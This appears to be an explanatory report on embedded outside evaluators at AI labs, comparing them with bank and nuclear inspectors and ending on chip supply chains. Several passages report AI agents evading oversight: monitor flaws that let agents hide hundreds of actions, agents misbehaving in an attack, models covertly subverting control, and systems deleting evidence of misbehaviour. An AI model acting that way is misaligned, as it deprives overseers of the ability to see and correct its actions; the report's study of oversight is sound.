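The government tests these models and also wants the companies that make them to invest in Britain. In February 2025, its technology department signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic to explore how Claude could improve public services and how AI could support economic growth. Anthropic also agreed to keep working with the institute on security research. The department announced the agreement on the day it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. The institute is part of the department, so ministers who hope Anthropic will expand in London are also responsible for the officials who test its models.

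This risk differs from the one that friendships in a shared office create. An official who has never met anyone from Anthropic could still feel pressure to soften a report if her minister were about to announce new jobs at the company. Drawing labs closer to London could increase that pressure by giving the government more jobs and investment to lose.

The institute's publications so far do not suggest that it has protected Anthropic. More than a year after the agreement, it named Mythos 5 as the source of most of the harmful actions in its own incident report. But outsiders see only what it publishes, so they cannot tell whether it dropped a test or softened a finding after talking to a lab or a minister. British law does not require labs to provide models before release, so the institute also has to stay on good enough terms with Anthropic to get the next one.

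## Outside evaluators with desks inside the labs

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the Berkeley evaluator, office space, company laptops and access to many of its internal systems. Embedded evaluators like these work inside a lab but for another organisation, which is the closest form of co-location between labs and the people who check them. A month later, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations, including METR.

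Outside testing is much older. OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. By July 2025, Anthropic had given one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, employee-level access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). In his September essay, Amodei made such access a standing policy at Anthropic, and Altman promised the same day that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

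### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's staff can use roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, Reuters reported on 15 October. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

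Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, in which the lab assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. It is reasonable to check that a partner can keep secrets before sharing more of them, but SecureBio now has a reason to avoid annoying the company that will decide whether to grant it those privileges.

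Anthropic is also planning model testing with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to others, including Hugging Face.

The terms followed difficult negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR published its own proposal the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked labs to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

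METR can judge a redaction only if it knows what was removed. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) read the full text and assessed how much Anthropic had redacted and whether its public reasons were sound. This gave readers who couldn't see the missing passages an outside opinion on whether the cuts were justified.

### OpenAI's four agreements

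OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate agreement covering its own subject. A dash means the published terms discussed here give no figure.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Length and team | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, six people | Two reports, with redactions |
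| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | – | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can provoke models to do so, whether they do so when OpenAI's staff use them, and whether their written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's team can consult code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can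 withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused, according to the terms quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

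METR will choose its own priorities within the training run it is examining. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two also plan a second assessment, of how well OpenAI monitors its models, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a non-profit, will see several models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It can ask for more access during the pilot and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

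Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Inside access matters most for these models, because outsiders can already test released ones from anywhere. The public will therefore learn the least about them, unless the committee acts on what it reads.

### The dispute over Altman's promise

Critics quickly compared these agreements with Altman's words in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves those employees in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for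 embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what evaluators will investigate and gives each evaluator different terms. It also treats the word "collaborations" in the announcements as a telling sign. The complaint about control is much stronger than the one about wording, because control determines what evaluators can find.

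The critics are right about the facts, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Whether OpenAI has broken the promise or only started slowly will depend on the next round. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a second assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. That would partly answer thezvi's complaint that none of the first four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

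OpenAI said the programme supports a different commitment, which it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls" under the accord. Four limited pilots could plausibly satisfy that clause. ITPro interprets OpenAI's statement as an admission that political pressure forced it to act, but OpenAI said only that the assessments support its commitments, and Altman had made his own promise more than two weeks before the accord.

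### What evaluators have found

The autumn agreements are too recent to have produced much, but earlier visits have. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions.

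OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. These fixes are the clearest change in safety practice that an embedded evaluator has produced, although METR and Redwood have not verified them. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so METR's later terms at Anthropic are an improvement.

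The two non-profits also investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave their three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. Their August report showed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved.

METR has also criticized Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI automating AI research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR (2026) kept this verdict in an updated version of the review, but the verdict is not known to have delayed a model.

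METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The first appeared five days after Anthropic announced the desks, so METR probably did most of the work under earlier arrangements.

### What a desk adds

Evaluators can test a model from almost anywhere. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra from London. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which evaluators can read without being in a lab's office.

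The same is true of code, training records and internal documents, at least technically. Labs may still insist that evaluators read them on site for security. During the July visit to OpenAI, staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on devices that never left the building. OpenAI imposed that condition to prevent leaks, and a locked room at its London office could also prevent them.

When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). Evaluators can also hold interviews like these by video, but they need to know whom to ask and what to ask about. Von Arx says that talking to staff helps evaluators find out what they are missing.

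A desk inside a lab is probably most useful for learning about things that nobody thought to disclose. An engineer might mention at lunch that her team stopped running a certain test in June. An evaluator in another city would have no reason to ask about the test, because it would be missing from the records. A worried employee can also approach an evaluator who works nearby without sending an email that the company could later read.

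OpenAI's agreement with Apollo restricts this kind of contact. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo might still be able to use documents to confirm a remark made at lunch and then publish it, but only if those documents cover the models and periods the two have agreed on. The access OpenAI lists for METR consists of model versions, training records and monitoring records. METR could do most of its work with these outside OpenAI's offices, or even outside the Bay Area. Anthropic's arrangement is therefore a better test of what physical presence adds.

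Location may also affect how often evaluators can visit. METR and Redwood are both in Berkeley, so the Hugging Face investigators only had to cross the bay when OpenAI invited them back. A team from London would have needed to fly in each time or stay for a long period. Goodfire and Transluce are also in the Bay Area, while Apollo Research began in London. OpenAI has offices in San Francisco and London, and Apollo's statement that its team will work "within OpenAI" could mean either one.

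If Apollo's team found as much as METR's, that would suggest an evaluator's home city matters little once the evaluator has access. But the two teams ask different questions and have different staff and contracts, so a difference in their results would be hard to attribute to location.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, whereas governments appoint the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security concerns, confidentiality concerns or conflicts of interest. A lab could use such powers to keep out its harshest critics.

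Payment is less of a concern for some evaluators because they accept none from the labs. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for this work, although companies have given it free access to models. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not depend on the labs for income. Transluce is not accepting payment either, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and a workspace.

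Labs influence evaluators more through access than through money. An evaluator that loses access has much less to report, and its donors may question the value of funding it. Still, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, and in October it received the deepest access of any evaluator. One case doesn't rule out capture, but it shows that an evaluator can criticise a lab without losing access.

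Goodfire, by contrast, produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work could still make models safer, but it should not be counted as independent oversight.

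Faculty has a conflict of interest through its owner, Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt Anthropic's models, so a damaging report from Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales. In Anthropic's favour, Faculty is only one of several evaluators, and METR examines the same lab without that commercial tie. Faculty's partnership is also at an early stage, and Faculty has less access than METR.

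OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules can stop an evaluator from joining a lab days after criticising it, but they do not change who selects the evaluators.

### How much six people can read

A frontier lab produces far more material than six people could read. METR's August report found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If three investigators had read for eight hours on each of their six days on site, they would have had about seven seconds for each item.

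They gave much of the reading to AI agents instead. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have much worse judgment than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Relying on AI agents to investigate misconduct by AI agents is also uncomfortable.

Evaluators can read a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a problem appears in a share *p* of the records, a random sample of *n* records has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of including at least one example. A sample of 3,000 would include an example about 95% of the time if the problem appears in one record out of 1,000, but only about 0.3% of the time if it appears in one out of a million. A small team can therefore detect common misbehaviour reliably, but it needs luck, good software or a tip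 from an employee to find something rare.

Sampling also requires complete records. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and evaluators can't sample a record that an agent has deleted. Six people can at least check how well the lab protects its records, which is a much smaller job than reading them.

### Trade secrets

Labs worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could carry valuable information to rivals, as Reuters reported in October. The concern is serious for METR because it now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

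METR's main answer is its confidentiality policy, which has six levels, from public information to material that only a few of its own staff can see (METR, 2026). The policy aims mostly to prevent leaks in conversation and through computer systems. METR also disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case.

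Labs can reduce the risk further by keeping devices on site, redacting reports and putting some subjects off limits, but each measure has a drawback. Information that a lab considers a trade secret can also be important for judging whether a model is dangerous. For example, an architecture that let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers and less in readable text would make the model harder to monitor. METR cannot inspect the architecture of Anthropic's models, so it might have to infer such a change from their behaviour.

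Evaluators can also carry useful safety knowledge between rival labs. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents, in an exercise METR published in March, and METR then helped do the same at OpenAI in July. What METR learned from the first exercise probably made it better at the second. If so, some safety knowledge passed from Anthropic to OpenAI without either lab having to share secrets directly. But METR's staff still know how Anthropic's monitoring works when they work with OpenAI, so the labs have to trust them to use their skills without revealing the details.

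### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and both linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property.

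Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to revoke that access afterwards.

OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had broken the policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It gave no further details publicly, saying only that its work required "a high degree of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). METR declined to comment.

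Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. That partly matches what Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI told them, so the dispute is largely about whether the information was confidential and whether they had permission to share it. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish, but it has not given the public enough detail to check its claim, and the three say it did not give them enough either.

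The dismissals could make embedded evaluation less effective even if they were justified. Employees who do not know what their former colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators nothing, even things they are allowed to share. METR also lost the person at OpenAI who knew its investigation best. In a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and others, the three researchers warned OpenAI's leaders that the affair had already made former colleagues less willing to speak freely. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

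Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull away from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, but chose a narrower scope than METR had asked for. Evaluators could help show whether staff have become more cautious by reporting, without names, how many employees approached them unprompted.

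## Resident inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Dario Amodei wrote that his proposal for embedded evaluators "has precedent in the banking industry", where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff. Anthropic repeated the comparison when it gave METR desks in October 2026. It argued that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside to spot dangers early. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also admitted the parallel was imperfect. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, instead sees the plan as modeled on the inspectors whom the American government stations at nuclear plants.

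Resident inspectors have worked in banks and nuclear plants for decades, so there is some evidence of what they notice, what they miss and how close they become to the people they inspect.

### Examiners inside large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises national banks. Its examiners visit most of them periodically but work full time at the largest, which are too big for periodic visits. American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* dates this resident programme to the 1990s. By 2013, about a quarter of the agency's examiners, some 620, worked on large banks.

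An examiner-in-charge leads the team at each bank. The team reads internal reports, questions managers and tests how well the bank controls particular risks. It writes to the bank about weaknesses that need attention and sends a quarterly letter on the most urgent ones. It also gives the bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, loan quality, management and other measures. If a bank leaves a serious problem uncorrected, the OCC can restrict its business, fine it or remove its executives.

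### What banks did when supervisors moved away

Being near a bank could make a supervisor better informed or more prone to capture. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) examined which effect was stronger by studying what banks did after an American regulator closed the field offices that had supervised them.

The economists compared the affected banks with similar banks in the same place at the same time. Comparing each bank only with its own past could have misled them, because a local recession might both weaken the banks and lead the regulator to close an office. The banks that had lost their local office paid out more cash, lent more and increased their leverage, relying more on borrowed money and less on shareholders' capital.

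Paying cash to shareholders is risky because it leaves a bank with less capital to absorb losses. A hypothetical bank with $100 million of assets and $10 million of capital can lose 10% of its assets before its capital is gone. If it pays its shareholders $3 million in cash, it has $97 million of assets and $7 million of capital, and a loss of just over 7% would use up that capital.

Gopalan and colleagues found that distance from the supervisor partly explained these effects. In an earlier summary of the research, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), they concluded that the benefits of local supervision outweigh the conflicts of interest it creates.

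A second study of office closures suggests that the increase in lending was harmful. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found that the affected banks had larger loan losses during the 2008–09 financial crisis and failed more often. Before the closures, nearby supervisors had made banks recognise bad loans sooner and had restricted large cash payouts. They had also given advice that improved banks' returns for the risk they took.

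Closing a supervisory office puts examiners farther from the bank, but it also replaces examiners who knew the bank well with new ones who need time to learn about it. Some of the extra risk might therefore have appeared even if the new team had worked nearby.

Field offices also deal mainly with smaller banks, which examiners visit rather than work in permanently. The two studies therefore compare nearby offices with distant ones, and neither measures the effect of stationing examiners inside a bank. METR already had the equivalent of a nearby office when it worked only from Berkeley. For AI, this research supports basing evaluators in the same region as a lab more than it supports moving them into the lab's building. Even that support is limited, because METR lacks enforcement powers such as a bank supervisor's power to forbid a payout.

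### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also supervises some of the largest American banks. In 2009, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. It agreed to give him access to its staff on condition that his results stayed secret.

According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim interviewed dozens of employees and concluded that the greatest obstacle to good supervision was the New York Fed's culture, which had become too deferential to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often pushed them into a consensus that weakened their findings. Beim recommended hiring experts who were willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

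Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, was one of the specialists who joined after his report, starting in October 2011. She worked inside Goldman Sachs, concluded that it had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them in 2014. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether the supervision had been too soft.

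Segarra reached a critical conclusion while working inside Goldman. By her account, the pressure came from her superiors at the New York Fed, and Beim had described the same kind of pressure two years earlier. A separate chain of command protects inspectors only if its leaders want to hear bad news. Moving examiners to another building would not have removed the pressure, although people often cite these episodes as evidence that examiners should not sit inside banks.

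### The attempt to move examiners out

In 2013, the OCC invited current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review its work. Jonathan Fiechter, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, led the group. Their report (OCC, 2013) advised moving most resident examiners out of the banks and into shared OCC offices.

The OCC already moved each examiner-in-charge every five years, but some junior staff had stayed at one bank for much longer. One of the reviewers' worries was that these examiners could grow stale and too close to the bank's middle managers, "giving rise to perceptions of regulatory capture". The reviewers reported no actual case of capture, but they spent little more than a week on site, which left little time to look for one.

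They were also concerned that examiners in different banks seldom spoke to one another, because someone who has seen only one bank's controls may assume those controls are good enough. The banks themselves wanted to hear more from examiners about how competitors managed risk.

The OCC (2014) agreed to reduce the number of examiners on site over time. In cities with several large banks, it planned to move examiners to a different bank every five years. It also planned to expand a central group of specialists from 21 people to 100. These specialists could compare the same risk across many banks. Examiners who stayed on site would keep real-time access to the bank's information systems and face-to-face contact with its managers.

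A follow-up review, also led by Fiechter and published by the OCC (2016), found that most examiners assigned to individual large banks still worked in them. A larger share of the large-bank staff worked in OCC offices, but mainly because the agency had added specialists. The new rotation policy excluded staff covered by union bargaining, and it let examiners change jobs within a bank's team without requiring them to change banks. The reviewers rated both reforms "Partially Implemented".

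Even so, the reviewers believed the OCC supervised large and midsize banks more effectively than it had three years earlier. If they were right, the OCC achieved much of the improvement without removing the desks, and the specialists probably contributed. But this was the reviewers' judgment, and they had no measure of how many problems examiners found before and after.

The reviewers also described how examiners could work from outside a bank, with secure remote access to its records, video links to its staff and a secure room for visits. AI evaluators could do much of their work the same way.

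### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, authorised its resident inspector programme in 1977 and posted the first inspectors in 1978. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979 led the NRC to expand the programme to at least two inspectors for each plant, who live nearby and work only there.

Federal rules require the plant's owner to give the inspectors free office space and the same access as regular employees, much as Anthropic promises METR. Plant staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Residents watch the control room, walk through the plant and check maintenance work. They report to one of the NRC's regional offices, which publishes most of their findings. The NRC has long limited postings to seven years so that inspectors do not become too attached to one plant.

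It is difficult to show how many more problems residents find than visiting inspectors would, because there is no group of American plants without residents to compare with. However, some cases in which residents missed problems are well documented.

In March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC had inspectors stationed there, but it learned about the sleeping from a tip. Two or three inspectors cannot watch a plant around the clock, so they depend on employees who are willing to report problems.

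The failure at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, was more serious. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors had known about clogged air filters and acid deposits on the lid. They had not realised how serious these signs could be, so they did not fully report them to NRC colleagues who might have understood.

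The inspectors got the evidence they needed by being on site, but they lacked the expertise to interpret it. Specialists elsewhere could not help because they never received the full information. The OCC's reviewers feared much the same outcome for examiners who worked alone in one bank.

Neither case shows whether the seven-year limit protects inspectors' objectivity. The NRC could compare what inspectors report in the first and last years of a posting, but the results would be hard to interpret, because a drop in findings could mean either that an inspector had become lenient or that the plant had fixed the problems she found earlier. Rotation also means losing each departing inspector's years of knowledge about how the plant really runs.

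### Which safeguards AI evaluators have

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the closest AI equivalent to these programmes.

| Safeguard | Bank examiners (OCC) | Nuclear residents (NRC) | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic chose METR |
| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees | Mostly plant owners, through compulsory fees | METR's donors |
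| Basis for access | Law | Law | Agreement with Anthropic |
| Power to order changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Ratings confidential | Most reports public | Public, with limited redactions |
| Limit on a posting | Five years for lead examiners | Seven years | None announced |
| Inspectors report to | The OCC | An NRC regional office | METR |

The payment row shows that the OCC and the NRC get most of their money from the companies they inspect. This is less of a problem than it would be for an AI evaluator, because a plant owner can neither refuse to pay nor hire a friendlier inspector. A bank has slightly more choice, since it can give up its national charter and move to a state regulator. METR accepts no payment from labs, so it is financially more independent of them than either agency is of the companies it inspects.

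METR's presence at Anthropic carries much less legal power than that of resident inspectors in banks and nuclear plants. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. This is correct, although withdrawing access after promising it so publicly would embarrass the company. Gyges also says the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That would be fair if Anthropic used METR's presence to argue against legal inspection, but a voluntary check can also exist alongside a compulsory one.

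METR's staff have a separate chain of command but are less separate socially. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR works from Constellation alongside some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

Rotation would do little about this. A bank examiner who moves to another bank sees much less of her former contacts, but an evaluator who left Anthropic's office after two years would go back to Berkeley and might have lunch with people from the same lab. In a hub, the ties that could compromise an evaluator may exist before the posting and continue after it.

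The evaluators also have ties to each other. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another of OpenAI's evaluators. Many evaluators grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has funded much work on AI risk. Two evaluators with the same background may be less independent of each other than they appear. These ties do not obviously favour the labs, though, because people who joined the field out of fear of AI may be quick to criticise a lab.

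Because METR works at more than one lab, it can make comparisons that many resident bank examiners could not. But its team inside Anthropic is kept separate from the rest of METR, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, though it could also repeat the problem at Davis-Besse if someone on the team sees a warning sign that only a colleague outside it would recognise.

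Evaluators are trying to agree on their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, asks labs not to use evaluators that the lab owns or governs, that have other significant business with the lab, or whose pay depends on their findings. On the same day, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's consulting work with Claude appears to breach the condition about other business. Anthropic's criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), exclude evaluators that hold shares in the company they assess. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and Anthropic adds that nobody has settled how to fund it.

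Financial auditing may be a better comparison than bank supervision. Companies choose and pay their auditors, and an auditor cannot order a company to change its business. The law requires audits of public companies and sets rules on auditors' independence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on auditing in other high-stakes industries and proposes that evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims a lab makes. California has started to write rules for such evaluators, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind them, warns that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

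If a law automatically halted a model's release after a negative evaluation, evaluators might hesitate to give one. The OCC's reviewers heard in 2013 that some examiners hesitated to lower a bank's rating from 2 to 3, because the lower rating automatically triggered restrictions that the examiners thought too harsh for that bank. The supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore avoided this problem by letting regulators choose a response to fit each case, with colleagues reviewing the decision for consistency. METR can call a lab's evidence inadequate without stopping a launch, so it has less reason to soften its language.

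## Chip factories, cloud providers and data centres

A lab's researchers and evaluators may share an office in San Francisco, but the chips that train its models are usually in another state. The supply chain for those chips spans at least four countries, and in most stages a single company handles most of the work.

1. ASML, in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the smallest circuits. They use extreme ultraviolet light, which ASML makes by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. No other company sells such machines.
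2. Nvidia, in Santa Clara, designs the chip and sends the design to Taiwan as a file.
3. TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers, layer by layer, over about three months.
4. SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make high-bandwidth memory. These stacks of memory chips deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy.
5. TSMC mounts the processor and memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia's new Rubin processor combines two large chips with eight stacks of memory.
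6. A cloud provider or a lab installs the finished servers in a data centre.

The shares below come from Stanford HAI for design, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) for manufacturing, and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) for memory. The packaging figure comes from UDN's *紐時：美國先進封裝仍幾乎仰賴台積電 成為AI重大瓶頸*, which summarises New York Times reporting. Synergy Research Group estimated the cloud figure.

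| Step | Leading company | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | Extreme ultraviolet machines |
| Chip design | Nvidia, California | Over 60% | World AI computing capacity, end of 2025 |
| Manufacture | TSMC, Taiwan | 72.5% | Contract chipmaking sales, second quarter of 2026 |
| Memory | SK hynix, South Korea | 50% | High-bandwidth memory, second quarter of 2026 |
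| Packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | About 95% | Advanced packaging, 2026 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Seattle | 29% | Cloud infrastructure spending, third quarter of 2025 |

The manufacturing figure understates AI's dependence on TSMC because it includes chips for phones and cars. TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. In contract chipmaking as a whole, its nearest rivals are Samsung, with 5.9% of the market, and China's SMIC, with 5.4% (The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026)).

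TSMC's share of the global foundry market has grown even as governments have spent heavily to spread chipmaking around the world. *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reports that the share was 64.4% in 2024. Some of the growth comes from higher prices. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned more than in the previous quarter despite shipping slightly less.

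Memory depends less on a single company. SK hynix's share fell from 64% to 50% in a year, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. But both companies are South Korean, and their combined share rose from 79% to 83%.

### Why the factories stay together

A chip factory runs day and night, and an interrupted gas supply can ruin wafers that are weeks into production. In 2025, a power failure at a gas supplier reportedly stopped TSMC's Arizona factory for several hours and forced it to scrap several thousand wafers. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026), which relays this from market reports, contrasts it with TSMC's smoother operations in Taiwan. One accident is weak evidence of a general difference, but a supplier that serves many factories in a small area can probably justify more spare stock and repair crews than one that serves a single site.

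Skilled workers are also hard to find elsewhere. In 2023, TSMC postponed its first Arizona factory because it lacked people who could install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train them. ASML keeps engineers near its customers' factories to install and repair its machines. Much of their knowledge is tacit, and they need to be beside the machine to apply it.

Packaging has been even slower to move. American subsidies since 2022 have helped build chip factories, but most of the testing and packaging that follows still happens in Asia. *Where the U.S.’s Chip Strategy Is Still Falling Short* (Shih and Lin, 2026) attributes this to Asia's lower costs, established suppliers and available workers.

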